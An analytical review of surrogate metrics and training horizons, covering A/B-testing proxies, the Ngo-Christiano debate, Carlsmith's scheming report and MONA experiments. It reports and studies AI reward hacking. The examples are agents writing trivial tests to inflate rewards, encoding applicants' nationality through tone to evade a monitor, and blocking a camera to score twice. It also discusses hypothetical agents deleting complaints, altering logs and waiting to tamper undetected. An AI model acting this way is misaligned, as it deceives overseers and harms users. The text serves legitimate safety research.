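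Two other recent papers change the short experiment itself. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) considers past records that show who received a treatment and what happened to them years later, but do not fully capture how those people differed from the others. The paper gives conditions under which a short experiment can correct for this by measuring the relevant characteristic in detail. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) works out whom to recruit and how to assign treatments so that a surrogate index estimates the long-run effect as precisely as possible. Both approaches still require assumptions that link the short experiment to the older data.

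When a company can measure the outcome it cares about but only imprecisely, it also has to decide how much to trust a more sensitive proxy. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a weighted average of the two that gives the true outcome more weight as the experiment grows. With the settings of his main simulation, the formula gives the proxy a weight of 0.93 with 1,000 users per arm and 0.11 with 20,000. Typical effects on the proxy are ten times as large as those on the true outcome in that simulation, so the proxy still has substantial influence at the lower weight. Chou observes that precise proxies tend to be less well aligned with the true outcome, so a company that chooses proxies for their sensitivity may lose accuracy.

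### Auditing a proxy

Before relying on a surrogate index, researchers can compare its predicted effects with the real ones across many completed trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) adapts a method from medicine for this purpose.

An average across trials can still hide failures for some groups of users. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, gives the example of a rise in watch time, which may predict that new users will stay but signal fatigue in heavy users. His audit combines three checks:

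- how closely effects on the proxy correlate with long-run effects across experiments
- how often the two have the same sign
- how often the proxy's effect within one group of users has the opposite sign to the overall long-run effect.

The checks are sensible, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weak. Amudala reports that decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-run outcome 98.4% of the time on average, across 80 simulated tests. The long-run outcome favoured launching in 79 of the 80 tests, and those proxies favoured it in all 80, so a company that launched everything would have done equally well. The tests varied so little because 50 were random slices of a single advertising trial, and the other 30 all compared personalised recommendations with random ones. In the recommendation tests, the proxy got the direction of the long-run effect wrong in 68% of the comparisons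 within user groups, though Amudala notes that some of these reversals could be due to chance.

### When the surrogate becomes the target

Suppose a company has tested 100 changes. In 95 of them, people visited more because the product had improved, and each extra weekly visit raised long-run retention by 1 point. The other five sent reminders, and each extra weekly visit they produced lowered long-run retention by 1 point. If both kinds of change had similar effects on visits, a regression would give a value of about 0.9 points per extra visit, and weekly visits would look like an excellent surrogate for long-run retention.

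The company then rewards its teams for increasing visits. Improving the product adds one visit a week and takes months of work, while stronger reminders add three and take an afternoon. The surrogate predicts that the reminders will raise retention by 2.7 points, but they lower it by 3. Each kind of change has the same effect per visit as before, but the surrogate fails because the company now makes a different mix of changes. The selection formula for policies has the same limitation.

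A workshop participant described a similar case to Sigerson and colleagues. A company might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer reflect the interest that had made it a good predictor. Participants generally thought that a surrogate works only for the kind of change it was learned from, such as notifications, and that it can become outdated even for that kind.

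Facebook's experiment with clickbait is evidence of this problem. Both groups of users had feeds ranked by algorithm, but one group's ranking had fewer terms to hold back low-quality posts. That group was more active after a month and less active after two years. The experiment shows that pursuing engagement with fewer restraints can raise early activity at the expense of later activity. We can't tell from it how much the surrogate deteriorated, because we don't know how well early activity had predicted later activity for Facebook's previous changes.

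Liang and colleagues' study of shopping chatbots comes closer to a direct test, because people's first ratings helped predict their purchases only when the chatbot had not been trained on such ratings. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update could have had the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found no arm in Netflix's experiments that looked good enough to launch after 14 days but had significantly reduced engagement after 63, even though Netflix presumably wanted its personalisation algorithms to increase engagement. Product teams may find few changes that exploit a surrogate because they design only a few versions at a time and can reject any that are obviously manipulative. Reinforcement learning can try millions of responses, so a surrogate may be less reliable as a training reward than it has been for product teams.

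Netflix has also changed the metric that guides its decisions. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past tests to estimate how much long-run value the company would have gained by using a new proxy to decide which changes to launch. The new proxy did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. Because the 123 tests took place before teams could see the new metric, they cannot show how well it works once teams try to raise it. The later tests could show this if Netflix kept some users on the old version of the product for several months after each launch and compared the predicted gain with the actual one.

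Some of those gains would fall short even if nobody exploited the proxy, because of the optimizer's curse. The company could allow for this by following a random sample of the changes it tested, including some it had rejected based on the proxy. If the proxy's predictions for this sample also became less accurate with each round of launches, the likely cause would be a weakening link between the proxy and long-run value.

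## Arguments for and against longer training episodes

A developer who does not trust a surrogate can run longer training episodes to observe the real outcome. Longer episodes take more compute and make updates noisier. Researchers also disagree about whether longer episodes are necessary, because a model trained on short tasks might learn to do what people want over any period. Some of the dispute is about safety, because training on distant results can reward a model for interfering with how people measure those results.

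### Whether slower checks would expose the difference

AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated what a model learns from quick measurements when GPT-3 was still the usual example of a large language model. Ngo pointed out that training needs cheap feedback on every attempt, whereas a developer can take a year to evaluate how one deployed system performed. Another participant guessed that a developer could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on the slower check.

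Ngo expected this check to be informative. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so he doubted that a model would carry over a goal specific to one task. It would more likely carry over something general, such as following instructions. A model that had never trained on the slow measurements would also have had no practice at gaming them. If it did well on them anyway, following instructions would be one of the few motives that could explain it. Developers would still tend to keep the systems with the best long-run results, but Ngo considered this a weak pressure because each round of selection takes about a year.

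Christiano answered that "do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly" is just as general as following the instructions. The two lead to the same behaviour until the model can make a result look better than it is. Ngo thought that a model would probably learn to follow the instructions first, because it reads the instructions but does not see the reward, and because it is bad at fooling people early in training. But Christiano thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them.

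He also gave an example in which the slower check fails. Suppose a model is trained on people's ratings after a week and checked in deployment against their ratings after a year, but what matters is how they would rate the results after a century. A model that passes may have learned to help people or to satisfy whoever does the rating, and the check cannot distinguish the two if both produce good ratings at one year.

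Christiano expected the gap between training and checking to shrink. He thought developers could collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also noted that a method that works from one second to one month has already covered six orders of magnitude and needs only about one more to reach two years. Counting orders of magnitude is weak evidence if the task changes along the way, as Ngo argued. The learning rates that Wu, Ren and colleagues tuned over 100 steps failed badly over 20,000, a little more than two orders of magnitude longer. However, a tuned learning rate is much simpler than a model that understands its task.

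The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings are more relevant to the dispute, because people's later ratings reflected problems that had not shown up in their immediate ones. This supports Ngo's view of slower checks, but only for checks that developers have not yet used in training. Neither Ngo nor Christiano had an experiment to settle how a more capable model would generalise. Christiano estimated a 25% to 75% chance of getting the intended result if developers really tried.

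### Extending the horizon after each failure

In a later discussion under an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, Christiano described what could happen once developers train on the slower checks. In his example, an AI writes code for a business. The business can test the code by having someone read it along with the AI's explanation, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually the better test, especially when the AI understands the code better than the reader does. But training on the result also rewards code that hides faults, alters the logs or deletes complaints during that hour.

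Suppose the business discovers the tampering weeks later, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back. It labels those cases as bad and adds them to the training data, which extends the horizon from an hour to several weeks. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that stay hidden longer. If the business repeats this every time it finds a problem, the failures that remain will be the ones it cannot detect or correct.

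Christiano added that selection could have the same effect without any training on the bad cases. In his illustration, 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. Suppose each round of checks removes 80% of the systems that tamper for short-term gain and none of those that wait for a better opportunity. The share with long-term goals then rises from 5% to 21% after one round, 57% after two and 87% after three. Both the 80% figure and the assumption that the patient systems are never caught are invented.

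One objection was that businesses would notice tampering. An AI that deletes complaints would hurt profits, so a company would have good reason to avoid it, as it does with dishonest employees and careless accounting. Christiano agreed that tampering would cost the business something, but he worried that any problem common enough to affect profits would also be easy to train away on the surface. He made what he called a wild guess of a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

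Barak thought companies could avoid long horizons altogether. In his view, the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range strategies to be worth much, so a company would give each AI a simple target, such as making a page load faster. Different systems, each with its own objective, would write, test and review the code. A manager can confirm that a page loads faster without understanding the code.

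Christiano expected companies to divide the work in this way, but was unsure how well people could referee it. He compared them to someone with no technical training who has to settle arguments between senior engineers who each care only about looking good that day. People usually manage such situations by learning over years whom to trust, which is a form of long-run feedback. Barak's targets also have the weakness of any short rollout. Unless one of the targets covered maintainability, no system in the chain would lose reward for making the program harder to extend.

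### Long episodes and long-term aims

Lengthening the episode and giving a model longer-term aims are separate choices. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines both in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later.

He first distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit a developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, this period cannot exceed six months, because consequences after July cannot affect any update.

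The incentivised episode can be longer than the developer intends. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take 1 point or give the next day's agent 10. If each day is a separate episode, one would expect the agent to take the point, as simple policy-gradient methods learn to do. But he cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which Q-learning, a method that tracks the average reward of each action, sometimes learned to choose giving almost 90% of the time. A developer therefore has to test whether a short episode makes an agent short-sighted.

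If episodes lasted a month, a reward-seeking model could gain from helping to seize control of the reward process, provided this brought it reward within the month. Training would still put no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that month. But Carlsmith thinks long episodes make longer-term aims somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He says part of this view is a hazy intuition he cannot justify.

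The alternative is to keep episodes short and reward actions that seem likely to have good long-run results. A company that wants higher profits next year cannot train a model on many year-long attempts, so it might reward the model for decisions that an assessor expects to raise next year's profits. One risk is that the model learns to impress the assessor. If it does learn to pursue profit, its aim extends beyond the episode, and the episode's length no longer limits how far ahead it plans. The assessor may also be unable to tell whether a plan would make the company successful by harming other people. Waiting three years would show this, but if the assessor rewards harmful and harmless plans equally, training does not favor either of the aims behind them.

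### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that uses short-sighted optimisation and an assessor's judgement, but restricts what the assessor may base that judgement on. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy chooses the action a_i in state s_i that maximises

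r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j)], summed from j = i + 1 to the end of the episode.

MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval reward, r_A:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula resembles bootstrapping after a single step, except that the estimate comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from observed outcomes.

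MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor now and exploit this later. Under MONA, the later gain does not reinforce the earlier action, so the agent learns to disable the sensor only if the overseer approves of doing so at the time. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the action as part of a hack, as long as the action doesn't look useful to them. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, just as Liang and colleagues' chatbot raised a customer's forecast with a false claim.

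Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if r_A, the overseer's estimate of tail value, equals the future reward the best policy would earn. If r_A instead equals the future reward an expert would earn, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert. The earlier example of three coding policies shows how much the result depends on the overseer's estimate. In the table, each policy counts as a single action, and its total is its rollout score plus the overseer's estimate of its tail.

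| What the overseer recognises | Quick | Thorough | Investing | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later harm and later benefit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Investing |
| Later harm only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Thorough |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Quick |

If the overseer cannot foresee any later effects, MONA produces the same policy as training on short rollouts without approval. MONA therefore still requires an estimate of what happens after the cut-off, which the overseer has to make.

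### What MONA did in three test environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and for the share of its own tests that the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten training runs of each.

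In the second environment, the model had to rewrite simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then rejected the English one. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

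The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. An agent that optimised over one step with accurate approval did the intended task, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons.

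These experiments show that the method can work in environments built to produce the problem. The two environments with language models last only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it would have had little to learn. Results from another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive. Ordinary reinforcement learning was supposed to produce stable collusion there, but the agents tried colluding and then gave it up, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

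### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's estimate in the loan environment by using the outcomes of decisions. A frozen copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model picked up the signal. They use this result to argue against hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues propose, and for approval based only on whether an action seems good beforehand.

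The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the simulated outcome was close to what the customer wanted, so feedback based on it corrected a misleading first impression. In the loan task, the outcome reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which nobody wanted, so feedback based on it brought those decisions back. Whether a developer should base feedback on outcomes depends on how well they measure them.

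Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts the result if the overseer were to finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects useful plans that the overseer does not understand |
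| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may spot a hack and count it as a success |
| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

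They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

This kind of safety reduces performance, since an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think the risks are still limited and developers can usually detect and correct reward hacks.

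MONA also does nothing about hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that looks up the expected answer to each test. A developer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. That is hard for a coding agent that takes hundreds of actions in a single turn, and splitting the turn requires many more approvals. Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model either. Ngo raised this objection in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue a hack for reasons that reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

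Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked one of the published results and tried a more realistic overseer. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. The version trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. These figures match the published claim, but Heath did not repeat the full training.

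He then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would do the intended task and the other whether it would cheat. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little opportunity to cheat, as he acknowledges, so the result cannot show that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as cheating, but MONA is meant for situations in which nobody can supply those labels.

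### How long current episodes are

In 2026, people discussing AI risk quoted a claim that developers were running reinforcement learning "over a week at most". The wording comes from the written summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Rohin Shah, published on 2 June 2026. Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper.

Shah's own words were less definite than the summary. In the transcript published by Wiblin, he rules out training over one-year runs and then says that maybe "we're going to do reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most". The summary turned this loose guess about the future into a statement about current practice with a lower limit. Shah also said he was speaking for himself and not for Google, so the claim is not a disclosure by Google of its episode lengths.

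He used the figure to argue that training is unlikely to give models ambitious long-term goals by default. If a model learns to cheat on tasks that last a week, he expects it to look for ways to get a high score within a week, which does not require taking over the world. He accepts that cheating on short tasks might generalise to longer ones, but he would not predict it. Carlsmith's analysis partly supports this, since training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about events after the incentivised episode. However, a model could still acquire such a goal in other ways.

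There is little other evidence about episode lengths. Most limits in published research are much shorter than a week, such as the few hours allowed in *VSearcher* and *KLong*. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its long-running models might act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. This describes how long the models may run in use. It does not show that OpenAI trains on runs of more than a week, because a model could keep working for longer than any episode it was trained on.

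A figure in days is also ambiguous, because simulated time can pass much faster than real time. Chen and colleagues' simulated company runs for 500 days, and a developer could train an agent in a similar simulation without waiting 500 days for each reward. The agent would learn from consequences more than a year away, but only those the simulator includes. With real users, a week would be long enough to see whether a colleague can extend an agent's code, but not whether a new customer will still be subscribed after six months.
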